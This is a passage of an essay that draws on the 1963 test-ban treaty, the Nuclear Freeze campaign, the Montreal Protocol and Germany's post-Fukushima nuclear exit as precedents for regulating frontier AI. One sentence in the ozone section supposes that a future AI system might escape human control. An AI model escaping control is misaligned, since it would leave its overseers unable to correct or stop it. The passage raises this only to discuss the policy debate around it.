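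On 2 July Khrushchev withdrew his offer on inspections but accepted the limited ban he had turned down two years earlier. When the American and British negotiators arrived in Moscow, he compared their assurances about inspectors to a cat's promise to eat the mice in a room but leave the bacon. The negotiators dropped the complete ban and agreed on the limited one in ten days. The three governments signed it on 5 August.

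Ratification needed a two-thirds vote in the Senate, which Kennedy thought he could win only with strong public support. Cousins ran a Citizens Committee for a Nuclear Test Ban to build that support. Kennedy also had to win over the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services. According to Kimball and Boese, he did so with a promise of "comprehensive and aggressive" underground testing, along with more money for the weapons laboratories. On 24 September the Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19. A majority of Republicans voted for it, according to the Council for Livable World's *Nuclear Test Ban Anniversary* (2009).

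### What the treaty stopped

The treaty was weaker than campaigners had asked for, and in one respect weaker than an option they had rejected. SANE's *A Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Now* (1961) demanded a ban on all tests, with pauses in testing where detection was still difficult. The pamphlet dismissed a "half-treaty" that would cover only the atmosphere and larger underground explosions.

| Place of test | SANE's demand, 1961 | The half-treaty SANE rejected | The 1963 treaty |
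| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Atmosphere | Ban | Ban | Ban |
| Under water | Ban | Not covered | Ban |
| Outer space | Pause, then ban | Not covered | Ban |
| Underground, large | Ban | Ban | Allowed |
| Underground, small | Pause, then ban | Allowed | Allowed |

The treaty did reduce fallout, which was what most people had feared. France and China never signed, but France stopped atmospheric tests in 1974 and China in 1980. The treaty has also lasted beyond the end of the Soviet Union, although its text, published in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, lets any party leave with three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten its supreme interests.

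The 1963 treaty did very little to reduce the danger of nuclear war. No later year had as many tests as 1962, but over the next three decades the Americans and Soviets each tested more bombs than they had before the treaty, nearly all of them underground. They used the tests to develop new weapons, including missiles that carry several warheads aimed at different targets. A writer in The New York Review of Books called the treaty "a bonanza for the military and its industrial allies". Kennedy had hoped it would also slow the spread of nuclear weapons, but China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the non-proliferation record that Yudkowsky cites owes more to a separate treaty of 1968.

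Americans' fear then fell sharply. In 1959, 64 per cent named war, especially nuclear war, as the country's most urgent problem, but by 1965 only 16 per cent did. The Student Peace Union had attracted hundreds of delegates to its conventions, but only 25 came in the spring of 1964, and the group disbanded.

The loss of public interest after the 1963 treaty resembles Downs's issue-attention cycle, though the sociologist David Meyer thinks explanations based on fatigue are incomplete. In *How to Save the World*, he argues that people stop protesting when the government seems able to manage the problem, whether or not it has solved it. The timing in 1963 fits his account quite well. Interest fell within months of the Senate vote, before the United States sent combat troops to Vietnam and gave the peace movement another cause. But the missile crisis had also ended peacefully, and relations with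 Moscow were improving, so the treaty doesn't fully explain the decline. Kimball and Boese similarly conclude that the treaty reduced the pressure for a complete ban by removing the most visible part of the arms race. Negotiators didn't finish a treaty banning all tests until 1996, and the United States Senate rejected it in 1999.

### The Freeze campaign

By the end of the 1970s relations between the superpowers were worsening again and arms control talks had stalled. Several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons on its own. In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, a young defence researcher, told them that if they asked both countries to stop, most Americans would agree. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published the following April, proposed an "immediate, mutual freeze on all further testing, production and deployment" of nuclear weapons (quoted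 in *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement*). The freeze also covered new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them.

Forsberg's plan for 1980 to 1984 was for the campaign to sign up peace groups first, then large interest groups, then the middle-class public, and only then enter electoral politics. The campaign's organisers put their headquarters in St. Louis to avoid looking like an East Coast protest group. Some supporters in western Massachusetts dismayed the leaders by putting a freeze on the ballot in November 1980, earlier than planned. They won in 59 of 62 towns.

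In Kingdon's terms, Forsberg had a proposal ready before the policy window opened in 1981. That year Ronald Reagan became president and began a large nuclear build-up, while some of his officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war. On 12 June 1982 nearly a million people marched in New York, the largest political rally in American history up to then. That autumn ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties held freeze referendums. The freeze won in nine of the states and in all but three of the local votes, with about 60 per cent of the ballots cast. Wittner notes in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that roughly a third of the national electorate was able to vote on it.

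Support for a freeze was broad but conditional. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 per cent in favour and 20 per cent against. But most people did not want a freeze that would lock in a Soviet advantage, and Reagan said the proposed freeze would do so. The day after the November votes, the Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* (1982) made the same argument, adding that the public had always opposed agreements that relied on the Soviets to police themselves. Agreement on AI rules also shrinks once pollsters ask about details.

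The White House took the campaign seriously. Reagan's national security adviser, Robert McFarlane, later told Wittner that he had chaired a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and elsewhere, and sent them around the country to speak against the freeze. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the movement. The FBI found no evidence that the Soviets directed it.

### Congress votes for a freeze

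Senators Edward Kennedy, a Democrat, and Mark Hatfield, a Republican, introduced a freeze resolution in March 1982. A month later the Federation of American Scientists predicted that the freeze movement might punish legislators who opposed it, much as anti-abortion voters did. In August the House of Representatives rejected the freeze by two votes. The Democrats then gained 26 seats in the midterm elections, and in May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 to 149.

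Such a big change in nine months is some evidence that elections influenced Congress, although the Republicans probably lost more seats because of the poor economy than because of the arms race. The version the House passed was weaker than Forsberg's proposal, because members had added an amendment under which the freeze would lapse unless cuts in weapons followed. A few weeks later the House voted to release money for the MX, a new long-range missile that a freeze would have stopped.

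The Republican-majority Senate rejected a similar resolution. Approval would have changed less than supporters hoped, because the resolution only urged the president to seek a freeze. Under the Constitution the president negotiates treaties, and Reagan did not want to negotiate this one. Congress could have forced him to negotiate by refusing to fund new weapons, but a member who had voted for the freeze could tell constituents that he had done his part and still vote to fund the MX missile.

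*Institutionalizing Dissent* (Meyer, 1993) uses the Freeze to examine how American political institutions cope with dissident movements, and traces the pattern to James Madison's ideas about government. Institutions that offer dissenters many points of access also give politicians many chances to adopt a movement's language and soften its demand. When Reagan began talking about arms control too, it became harder to persuade people that they needed to march.

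The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan, who opposed it, won re-election with 49 of the 50 states. Press coverage had already fallen sharply after 1983. The campaign had failed to get its policy adopted despite 72 per cent support, a million marchers and a favourable vote in the House.

### Who deserves credit for the 1987 treaty?

In December 1987 Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. These included the cruise and Pershing II missiles that the United States had deployed in Europe from 1983, despite mass protests there.

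Wittner gives much of the credit to the Freeze and its European counterparts. His evidence is mostly timing and the recollections of officials. Reagan first said publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought" in April 1982, weeks after the freeze resolution reached Congress. According to his secretary of state's memoirs, Reagan suggested in the autumn of 1983 that he might go to Moscow and propose abolishing nuclear weapons if arms control remained an issue. Gorbachev told the *Washington Post* in 1988 that his new foreign policy had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations, among others.

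The most specific evidence concerns the "zero option", Reagan's offer in November 1981 to cancel the new American missiles if the Soviets scrapped theirs. The History News Network reports that Richard Burt, a State Department official, told an activist that evening that the idea had come from protesters' banners. The 1987 treaty closely matched the offer. But the banners were European, and Reagan made the offer before most Americans had heard of the Freeze. The administration also intended the offer to weaken the protesters, and many officials expected Moscow to refuse.

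Those who credit Gorbachev can point out that Moscow refused a deal until he came to power in 1985. Soviet negotiators walked out of the talks in November 1983, when the first American missiles arrived. Gorbachev later accepted terms under which the Soviet Union destroyed about 1,850 missiles and the United States about 850, and he agreed to admit American inspectors. By then the Freeze had faded. His remarks about peace groups to an American newspaper could support Wittner's argument, but he had good reasons to flatter the Western public. He also badly needed to spend less on weapons.

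Others credit American military strength. ZNetwork quotes George Bush saying of Reagan's build-up that "the Russians couldn't keep up and it destroyed them", and that listening to the "nuclear freezers" would have prolonged the Cold War. The best evidence for this view is the American missiles that arrived in Europe in 1983. If protesters had stopped them, Reagan would have had much less to trade in 1987. This view explains less well why Reagan wanted to trade at all, since he had opposed every earlier nuclear arms agreement. His personal horror of nuclear war may explain that, without any influence from protesters.

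Meyer distrusts memoirs and interviews as evidence of the movement's influence, because officials rarely admit that protesters influenced them. He prefers to track policy over time and look for changes that are hard to explain any other way. By that method, he credits the movement with helping to limit how many MX missiles and B-1 bombers the United States built, and with pushing Reagan back towards arms control, which gave Gorbachev room for reform at home. Meyer acknowledges that the effect of the protests is hard to isolate because so much else was changing at the same time. Bradford Martin takes a similar middle position in an extract from *The Other Eighties* published by Macmillan. He thinks the movement had limited power but forced policymakers into a less confrontational approach.

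I find the case for some influence convincing, mainly because McFarlane and Burt had little reason to exaggerate their opponents' strength. Their accounts show that protest changed what the administration said and offered, but they can't show that it produced the treaty, which also needed a Soviet leader willing to accept the offer.

### Why one campaign got a treaty sooner

SANE demanded a complete test ban, so the partial ban of 1963 is not evidence that campaigners should ask for less. Neither government would accept the other's terms for inspections, and the negotiators kept only the part of SANE's demand that needed no inspectors. The Freeze never got as far as a dispute over inspections, because Reagan refused to negotiate a freeze. A freeze on production would probably have been even harder to verify than a ban on underground tests, because inspectors would have needed access to factories.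 The agreement reached in 1987 covered one class of missiles, and by then Gorbachev was willing to let inspectors in.

The test ban also left its opponents with most of what they wanted. The weapons laboratories kept their work and got more money. A freeze would have ended the MX, the B-1 and several other programmes, all of which had contractors and members of Congress to defend them. Patashnik's argument about policy feedback also applies to the 1963 treaty, since nobody with much power had a reason to attack it once it was in force.

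Fallout also had identifiable victims, and parents could read reports of it in their own city's milk, whereas the Freeze campaign was about a war that hadn't happened.

None of this would have been enough without willing leaders. Khrushchev rejected the same limited ban when it was offered in September 1961. The terms had hardly changed by July 1963, but the missile crisis had frightened both him and Kennedy, and Kennedy had become willing to campaign for a treaty. In the 1980s the Freeze faced a president who was organising against it. Two cases are too few to show how much a narrower proposal would have helped.

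The later treaty has also proved less durable. The United States left it in 2019, after accusing Russia of violating it.

### What happened to the organisations

SANE and Women Strike for Peace both survived the loss of interest after 1963, mostly by turning to the Vietnam War. Older pacifist groups, such as the American Friends Service Committee, kept working on disarmament through the 1970s, and they adopted and published Forsberg's proposal in 1980. She would have had a much harder time without existing organisations to support it. In 1987 SANE merged with the Freeze campaign, and the combined group later took the name Peace Action. It still exists but gets far less public attention than the movement did in 1982.

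Government bodies also lasted, as Downs would have expected. Congress created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency in 1961, partly in response to political pressure, and its staff worked on arms control until the State Department absorbed the agency in 1999.

The remaining campaigners kept returning to the old demand for a complete test ban. Robinson remembers an organiser of the 1961 women's strike telling a press conference in 1988 that the ban was unfinished business. In 1992 Hatfield, who had sponsored the freeze resolution, helped add a halt in testing to a spending bill. President George H. W. Bush disliked the provision but signed the bill, and American tests stopped that autumn. The Soviet Union had collapsed the year before, which made the halt much easier to pass than anything SANE had asked for in 1961.

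## The ozone layer and the Montreal Protocol

The ozone campaign achieved far more than either nuclear campaign. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to halve their output of the main chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and by 1992 they had agreed to stop making most of them. The treaty is still in force, and every member of the United Nations belongs to it. The case also helps us judge what public alarm contributes, because Americans became alarmed about ozone in the mid-1970s, lost interest by 1980, and grew alarmed again after 1985.

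### Spray cans

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974, before anyone had measured any loss of ozone, two chemists at the University of California, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, proposed that CFCs drift up into the stratosphere, where sunlight breaks them apart and releases chlorine. The chlorine acts as a catalyst, so a single atom can destroy many ozone molecules. Ozone absorbs ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

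Consumers reacted faster than the federal government. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) describes how Johnson Wax announced in 1975 that it would stop using CFCs in its sprays. Other consumer brands followed, which put up to a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. DuPont was the world's largest CFC producer, with more than half of American capacity. Oregon banned CFC sprays, and legislators in a dozen states introduced bills to regulate CFCs. By the time federal agencies banned most CFC sprays in 1978, the market for them had already shrunk. CFCs in sprays were easy to replace because other propellants and pump bottles did the same job.

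DuPont thought activists had grossly distorted public perceptions, which amounts to saying the public had panicked. Molina and Rowland's chemistry turned out to be right, and they shared a Nobel Prize in 1995.

According to DuPont, world CFC production stayed below its 1974 peak until 1983. But public interest faded after the spray can ban, much as Downs's issue-attention cycle would predict. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) proposed extending the limits to other uses, and DuPont helped organise an industry lobby against the proposal, the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy. The lobby was barely needed, because the National Academy of Sciences soon cut its forecast of ozone loss from 16 per cent to between 2 and 4 per cent, and the Reagan administration disliked new regulation. DuPont stopped paying for research on substitutes. By the mid-1980s, growth in refrigeration, car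 air conditioning and foam had more than offset the fall in CFC use in spray cans.

### A lawsuit and a deadline

The first alarm led Congress to amend the Clean Air Act in 1977, requiring the EPA to regulate any substance that it could reasonably expect to damage the ozone layer and endanger the public. In 1984, when few people were paying attention to the issue, the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, sued the agency for failing to do so. It argued that the EPA had in effect conceded the danger in its 1980 proposal. The settlement required the EPA to decide by 1987 whether to regulate.

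In March 1985 governments adopted the Vienna Convention, which committed them to share research but not to cut anything. At the last moment the United States and its allies added a resolution that restarted talks on a binding protocol, with 1987 as the target. EARTH Magazine's *Benchmarks* points out that the convention was adopted two months before anyone published a paper on the ozone hole.

### How much the ozone hole mattered

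In May 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone over their Antarctic station had fallen about 40 per cent since the 1960s. No model had predicted this. Later that year NASA scientist Pawan Bhartia presented a satellite image of the hole. Kuthunur, writing for the History channel's website, quotes him as saying that people "only had to look at a picture". IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy* (2021) describes rumours of blind sheep. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of "an emergency that will make Chernobyl look like a trash fire".

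Accounts differ on whether any of this moved the negotiators. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer*, the hole spurred governments to adopt the protocol. Maxwell and Briscoe call it a "political trigger", because a hole drew attention that a declining trend could not. Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, disagrees. In his Senate testimony, *The Case of the Montreal Protocol*, Benedick (2005) says that during the talks most scientists considered the hole an anomaly, possibly with natural causes. The case for controls rested instead on computer models of a slow global decline that nobody had yet observed. Edward Parson, who wrote a detailed history of the ozone negotiations, also gives the hole a limited role and puts more weight on an international scientific assessment and on the American officials who pushed for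 deep cuts.

The dates support Benedick and Parson on how the talks began, since the lawsuit and the Vienna resolution both came before the hole was reported. An indirect effect is harder to rule out. When DuPont backed production limits in 1986, its spokesman cited the 40 per cent drop in ozone over the South Pole, according to Montague's newsletter *DuPont Now Favors Controls on Chemicals Harming Earth's Ozone*. The hole probably also made officials and companies expect stricter laws at home.

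Even so, the treaty nearly failed. The European Community led the opposition, and Benedick's team came across an official European instruction on the letterhead of Atochem, a French CFC producer. Some of Reagan's own officials tried to weaken the American position. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive (2024) show that the Council of Economic Advisers helped win the cabinet argument, and that Reagan gave handwritten guidance on the negotiations.

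The ozone hole's effect on policy was clearest after governments signed the Montreal Protocol. In March 1988 an international panel concluded that CFCs were responsible for the hole, and that ozone had also declined over North America, Europe and Asia. Governments then replaced the protocol's 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out.

### How the protocol works

The 1987 text covered eight chemicals. It froze CFC use at the 1986 level and then required a 20 per cent cut by mid-1994 and a further 30 per cent by mid-1999, as the Los Angeles Times' *Food Package Industry to Cut Ozone Threat* reported the following year. Falkner (2005) calls this a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution, and argues that later revisions made it effective. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) calls this approach "start and strengthen".

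Panels of scientists, engineers and economists, many from industry, regularly report to the Montreal Protocol's members on the state of the ozone layer and on which substitutes are ready. Governments can then tighten the schedule for reducing any chemical the treaty already covers. They try to reach consensus, but a two-thirds majority can decide if it includes most of the richer countries and most of the poorer ones. Such an adjustment binds every member within months without new ratification, so a hostile national legislature cannot block it. Adding a new chemical takes an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. By 2005 the list of controlled chemicals had grown from eight to over 90.

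Trade limits gave countries a reason to join the Montreal Protocol. Members had to stop importing CFCs from non-members in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993, so a country that stayed out would lose most of its suppliers and customers. An official from the Office of the United States Trade Representative helped write these rules. In an oral history recorded by ADST, an association of American diplomats, the official recalls that the State Department had to pay for the official's travel because the trade office had no budget for environmental talks.

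Poorer countries had a reasonable complaint, since richer ones used more than 80 per cent of all CFCs. The protocol gave them ten extra years, and in 1990 richer countries agreed to a Multilateral Fund to help pay for the switch. China and India joined only after that. The fund still operates. In November 2026 governments agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, according to the Ozone Secretariat, with nearly half left over from earlier years. Refindustry's *ABRAVA tracks Montreal Protocol talks affecting Brazil's HVACR sector* (2026) reports that the protocol's expert panel had estimated the need at $1.28 billion to $1.75 billion.

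### Why DuPont changed sides

In 1975 DuPont promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a significant threat, and for a decade it said the science was too uncertain. In June 1986 two of its scientists tested what would happen if production kept growing, and found significant ozone loss in almost every scenario. One of them and the head of the industry lobby also thought strict American regulation was inevitable unless companies acted first. In September the lobby and then DuPont announced that they would support international limits.

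The limits also suited DuPont commercially. CFCs had become a low-margin product, and American producers had lost about a fifth of the world market because of the American spray can ban, while their European rivals carried on. A treaty would bind the Europeans too. DuPont's chemists had identified substitutes by the late 1970s, but these were expected to cost five to ten times as much, and nobody would buy them while CFCs were legal. Customers could afford the difference, because the coolant is a small part of the price of a refrigerator. DuPont was also one of only a few large companies with the expertise to make the new chemicals.

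DuPont said that it had simply followed the evidence in deciding to phase out CFCs. On 4 March 1988 its chairman refused a request from three senators to stop making them. Less than two weeks later the scientific panel reported, and by the end of the month DuPont had announced the phase-out. An executive told Congress that nobody had discussed the financial effect that week. Maxwell and Briscoe are sceptical because DuPont had been moving towards substitutes since 1986. *Du Pont*, a harsher account, points out that the company was still telling Congress in 1987 that there was "no immediate crisis". The new evidence most likely determined when DuPont acted, while its commercial position made acting affordable.

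This looks a lot like regulatory capture, because DuPont, the largest CFC producer, backed a rule that would create a market for its more expensive products. But the rule also protected the public, and DuPont did not get everything it wanted. Congress taxed the windfall profits from CFCs and limited some of the substitutes, while electronics firms switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions.

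### The results, and a test of enforcement

Countries have phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports projections from the 2022 scientific assessment. If current policies remain in place, ozone should return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

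The recovery is slow because CFCs stay in the air for decades, and the size of the hole varies from year to year with the weather. The 2025 hole was one of the smallest since the early 1990s, while the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026), the American agency that measures the hole with NASA, attributes the size of the 2026 hole to an unusually strong polar vortex. It estimates that the hole would have been one to two million square miles larger if chemical levels were still as high as in 2000.

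The most serious known violation involved CFC-11, which countries had to stop producing by 2010. In 2018 the NOAA chemist Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that emissions had risen by about a quarter since 2012, which suggested that somebody was making it again. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then found Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using it because it was cheap. In 2019 another team used air measurements from South Korea and Japan to trace 40 to 60 per cent of the increase to eastern China. The Chinese government cracked down, and by 2019 global emissions had fallen back to roughly their earlier level.

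Enforcement worked in this case, but it took years and depended on scientists who happened to be measuring air that carried the emissions. The protocol has no inspectors of its own, so the outcome depended on China's willingness to act once the evidence was public. Nobody has located the source of the rest of the increase, partly because monitoring stations cover only some regions.

That weakness remains. Measurements of HFC-23, a powerful greenhouse gas that the protocol now covers, show higher emissions than countries report. At their meeting in November 2026, governments only encouraged each other to share data voluntarily and could not agree on arrangements for new stations. Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026) reports that the WMO warned that the ability to track the ozone layer's recovery is disappearing.

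The protocol also has a legal gap. It exempts CFCs and similar chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, because negotiators assumed that only 0.5 per cent would escape. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026), in *Continuing Industrial Emissions are Delaying the Recovery of the Stratospheric Ozone Layer*, find that much more escapes, which could delay recovery at middle latitudes by about seven years.

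### How far the comparison with AI goes

The most encouraging similarity is the small number of producers. Fewer than half a dozen companies dominated the market for CFC substitutes, and a similarly small group builds frontier AI. If an AI company expects to cope with strict rules better than its rivals, it may support those rules out of self-interest, as DuPont did.

CFC substitutes had no cost advantage over CFCs, and they sold because governments restricted CFCs. Even if Newman was right to doubt that safe AI would ever have a cost advantage over unsafe AI, this precedent is a reason for optimism about rules that require safer versions of the same product. It is much less relevant to a ban on superintelligence. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, whereas the capability that makes an advanced AI dangerous is also what customers want to buy.

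DuPont could give up CFCs because it sold many other things, whereas frontier models are OpenAI's and Anthropic's main business. Governments also want AI for their armed forces, and few had comparable military reasons to keep CFCs. Cheating on the protocol got a country cheaper foam, but cheating on an AI treaty might give it a military advantage, so other countries would want much stronger proof of compliance before signing. CFCs leave traces in the air that foreign scientists can measure. Inspectors might find a large data centre, but it would be harder to tell what its owners were training there.

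Governments signed the Montreal Protocol before anyone had proved that CFCs caused the ozone hole, which weakens the objection that the evidence on AI is disputed. They could start with a modest rule because they expected to have time to tighten it. Whether there is time to do the same with AI depends on who is right in the disagreement between Yudkowsky and Greenblatt about partial measures. The science on ozone also became much clearer within months of the signing, when researchers flew into the hole and measured the chlorine, but no comparable measurement would settle whether a future AI system will escape control.

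The protocol's design may be easier to copy than its politics. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* (2024) recommends its mix of incentives and penalties as a model for countering cyber threats. An AI treaty could let members tighten safety requirements without a new round of ratification, and forbid the sale of advanced chips to countries that stay out. The chip rule could be powerful, but only if the countries with the few advanced chip factories joined first.

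## Nuclear power after Fukushima, in Germany and elsewhere

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami disabled the cooling systems at the Fukushima Daiichi power station in Japan, and three reactors melted down. Safety requirements rose worldwide (OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, 2019), but only some governments decided to give up nuclear power. The campaigns over nuclear tests and ozone are hard to compare because they responded to different events in different decades. Fukushima, by contrast, gave every country the same focusing event at the same time, so most of the variation in their responses must come from differences between the countries.

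### A law without an accident

Germans were protesting at reactor sites by the mid-1970s. The Martens Centre's *Regional elections in Germany* traces the movement against nuclear power and the campaign against nuclear weapons to similar fears. Activists from both founded the Green party in 1980. In 1986 fallout from the Chernobyl accident landed on much of the country. In 1998 the Greens entered the federal government for the first time, as junior partner to Gerhard Schröder's Social Democrats.

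Schröder's government negotiated an exit from nuclear power with the reactor operators, and parliament made it law in 2002. *Same events, different trajectories*, by Dei, Locatelli and colleagues, lists the main terms: no new reactors, no reprocessing of spent fuel from 2005, and a limited life for each existing reactor. The last one would close in about 2022. No accident on the scale of Chernobyl had happened for 16 years, so the law owed much more to a patient movement, and to a party whose votes the chancellor needed, than to sudden alarm.

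The phase-out law survived unchanged for eight years. In 2009 Angela Merkel, a Christian Democrat, formed a coalition with the business-friendly Free Democrats, and the following year they extended the reactors' lives, in some cases into the 2030s. This brought the protesters back. The Christian Science Monitor's *How Germany's Greens rose from radical fringe to ruling power* describes crowds blocking a shipment of radioactive waste in autumn 2010. Demonstrations were still going on when the tsunami hit Japan in March 2011, and the protesters were demanding a phase-out that parliament had once enacted.

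### Twelve days before an election

On 15 March Merkel suspended the extension for three months and took the seven oldest reactors offline. Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020) report in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* that 250,000 people demonstrated in the days and weeks after the accident. The Christian Democrats had governed Baden-Württemberg, a rich state with four reactors, for almost six decades, and its voters were due to elect a new parliament on 27 March. According to PRI (2011), Merkel's economy minister told business leaders at a private meeting that the suspension was a political ploy, and somebody leaked the minutes to a newspaper.

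If it was a ploy, it failed. The Greens doubled their share of the vote to 24.2 per cent and won enough seats with the Social Democrats to take over the state government. A survey reported by OSW (2011), a Polish research centre, found that 87,000 former Christian Democrat voters and 61,000 former Free Democrats had switched to the Greens. Merkel said the debate over Fukushima "was clearly what led to our defeat". The Christian Science Monitor also mentions local fury over an expensive railway project in Stuttgart, which the Greens opposed. The two winning parties finished only about three points ahead of the old coalition, so either issue could have decided the election.

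In June 2011 Germany's federal parliament voted by 513 to 79 to close every reactor by the end of 2022. The seven oldest, and an eighth already out of service, never restarted. Most of the law's opponents wanted a faster phase-out, though Grist says this of the opponents in general.

The state election helps explain why Merkel acted within four days, but she had already lost it by the time she made the closures permanent. Dei and colleagues suggest a longer-term motive: Christian Democrats feared that nuclear power would lose them votes and rule out the Greens as a future coalition partner. The Free Democrats had fallen to 5.3 per cent in Baden-Württemberg, just above the threshold for winning seats, so Merkel's party had good reason to want another possible partner. Merkel said that events in Japan had changed her mind. That may also be true, but nobody can separate her convictions from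 her interests, because she had both as reasons to support the same law.

### Five countries compared

| Country | Nuclear share of electricity before the accident | What the country did next | Position in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | About a quarter | Closed eight reactors at once and the rest by April 2023 | No reactors running |
| Italy | None | Voters rejected a plan to build new reactors | Government wants to allow them again |
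| Switzerland | About two fifths | Banned new reactors but kept existing ones | Parliament has voted to lift the ban; voters decide in February 2027 |
| France | About three quarters | Kept its reactors | Committed to nuclear power |
| United Kingdom | About a sixth | Kept its reactors and its plans for more | Committed to nuclear power |

Italy had closed its four plants after a referendum in 1987, a year after Chernobyl. Silvio Berlusconi's government wanted to return to nuclear power, but its opponents had forced a second referendum before the Fukushima accident, and the vote took place three months after it. About 94 per cent of those who voted rejected the plan. Like Germany, Italy had an organised opposition that already had a proposal. But Italy had no working reactors, so it could drop the plan without losing any existing electricity supply.

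The Swiss anti-nuclear movement was as old as the German one. Protesters occupied a building site at Kaiseraugst in 1975, and in 1990 voters approved a ten-year halt to new plants. In May 2011 the government decided on a gradual exit, but voters did not approve the law that bans new reactors until 2017. Existing reactors may run for as long as the regulator considers them safe.

In Britain, Labour and the Conservatives both favoured nuclear power. The main environmental groups had largely stopped campaigning against it as they turned to climate change, according to Dei and colleagues. The Liberal Democrats had long opposed new reactors but had joined a coalition government in 2010 after agreeing to abstain on the question. Two months after the accident, BusinessGreen's *Europe divided over nuclear power after Fukushima disaster* reported that British and French officials were lobbying to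 weaken European safety checks.

Political organisation does not explain every country's nuclear policy. France had a large anti-nuclear movement in the 1970s, and tens of thousands marched on the Creys-Malville reactor site in 1977, where one demonstrator died in the clash with police. But the state owned the main electricity company, and a small group of officials and engineers settled nuclear policy among themselves. Fukushima still had a delayed effect. In November 2011 the Socialists, who wanted Green support in the next year's elections, promised to cut nuclear power's share of electricity from 75 to 50 per cent. Parliament made this a legal target for 2025, later postponed it to 2035, and abolished it in 2023, by which time France had closed two reactors.

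### What explains the difference

*The effects of the Fukushima disaster on nuclear energy debates and policies* compares 12 democracies over the two years after the accident. It suggests that an accident is more likely to change policy if protest is intense, the public agrees with the protesters, and the protesters have major political allies. Protest is more likely to be intense where campaigners can use an existing debate and existing organisations. These hypotheses come from the 12 cases, so the same cases can't be used to test them. They do fit what happened in France, where the target became law when a large party needed the Greens and was dropped when governments no longer needed them.

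Dei and colleagues put more weight on how governments make decisions. They argue that Italy and Germany let citizens decide more directly, which exposed nuclear policy to fear, whereas France and Britain insulated it. This explanation fits Italy but fits Germany poorly, because Germany holds no national referendums on energy law. Merkel's reversal went through the cabinet and parliament, just as a British one would have. The Swiss vote on more questions than anyone else in Europe, yet they took six years to pass a milder law than the one Germany passed in under four months. Dei and colleagues describe themselves as engineers experienced in the nuclear sector, and they tend to treat support for nuclear power as the informed view.

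A country's reliance on nuclear power does not reliably predict whether it kept nuclear power after Fukushima. Britain relied on it less than Germany did and kept it, while Switzerland relied on it more and voted to phase it out. Reliance may have affected how far each country went in giving up nuclear power. The Swiss could forbid new reactors without losing any electricity, while a French government that closed every plant would have had to replace most of the country's supply.

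Prior organisation with an ally close to power best explains the outcomes in all five countries. But five countries is a small sample, and the organisation partly grew out of earlier alarm. German towns where Chernobyl's fallout contaminated milk and vegetables gave the Greens a generation of supporters. If organisation helped bring about the 2011 law, so did the alarm that followed Chernobyl in 1986.

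### What the German exit cost

Jarvis and colleagues (2022) later published a revised version of their paper in the *Journal of the European Economic Association*. They asked what German power stations would have done if the reactors had stayed open. Deschenes (2022) explains in *Out of phase* that the team trained a machine-learning model on electricity data from 2010 to 2019. The model predicts each power station's hourly output from electricity demand, coal and gas prices, the supply of renewable power and the limits of the grid. The team used it to compare the decade with and without the closures, and counted the difference as the effect of the exit. They then estimated the health effects of the extra air pollution and their monetary cost.

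Coal and net imports replaced most of the lost nuclear power. The cost was €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from deaths caused by air pollution from fossil fuels. Wholesale electricity prices also rose.

The 2020 version shows that German coal plants produced about as much in 2017 as in 2010, while renewable capacity more than doubled. The new wind and solar power was enough to make up for the closed reactors, but it could have replaced coal if the reactors had stayed open. By Grist's account of the first version, Germany would then have burned a third less coal for electricity and a quarter less gas.

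The figure of 1,100 extra deaths a year that newspapers usually quote also comes from the first version of the economists' study. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* reports that the figure was based on a 12 per cent rise in local air pollution. That version put the total cost at about $12 billion a year, or roughly €11 billion at the time, well above the range in the published version. The later reduction could reflect fewer deaths, a lower value for each death, or both, so 1,100 is best treated as an early estimate that may be too high.

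The pro-nuclear campaign group WePlanet claims in *The German Nuclear Phase-Out* (2026) that the exit had caused about 24,000 premature deaths and 950 million tonnes of carbon dioxide emissions by March 2026. That is around 1,600 deaths a year, about 50% more than the economists' original figure.

### How well the estimate stands up

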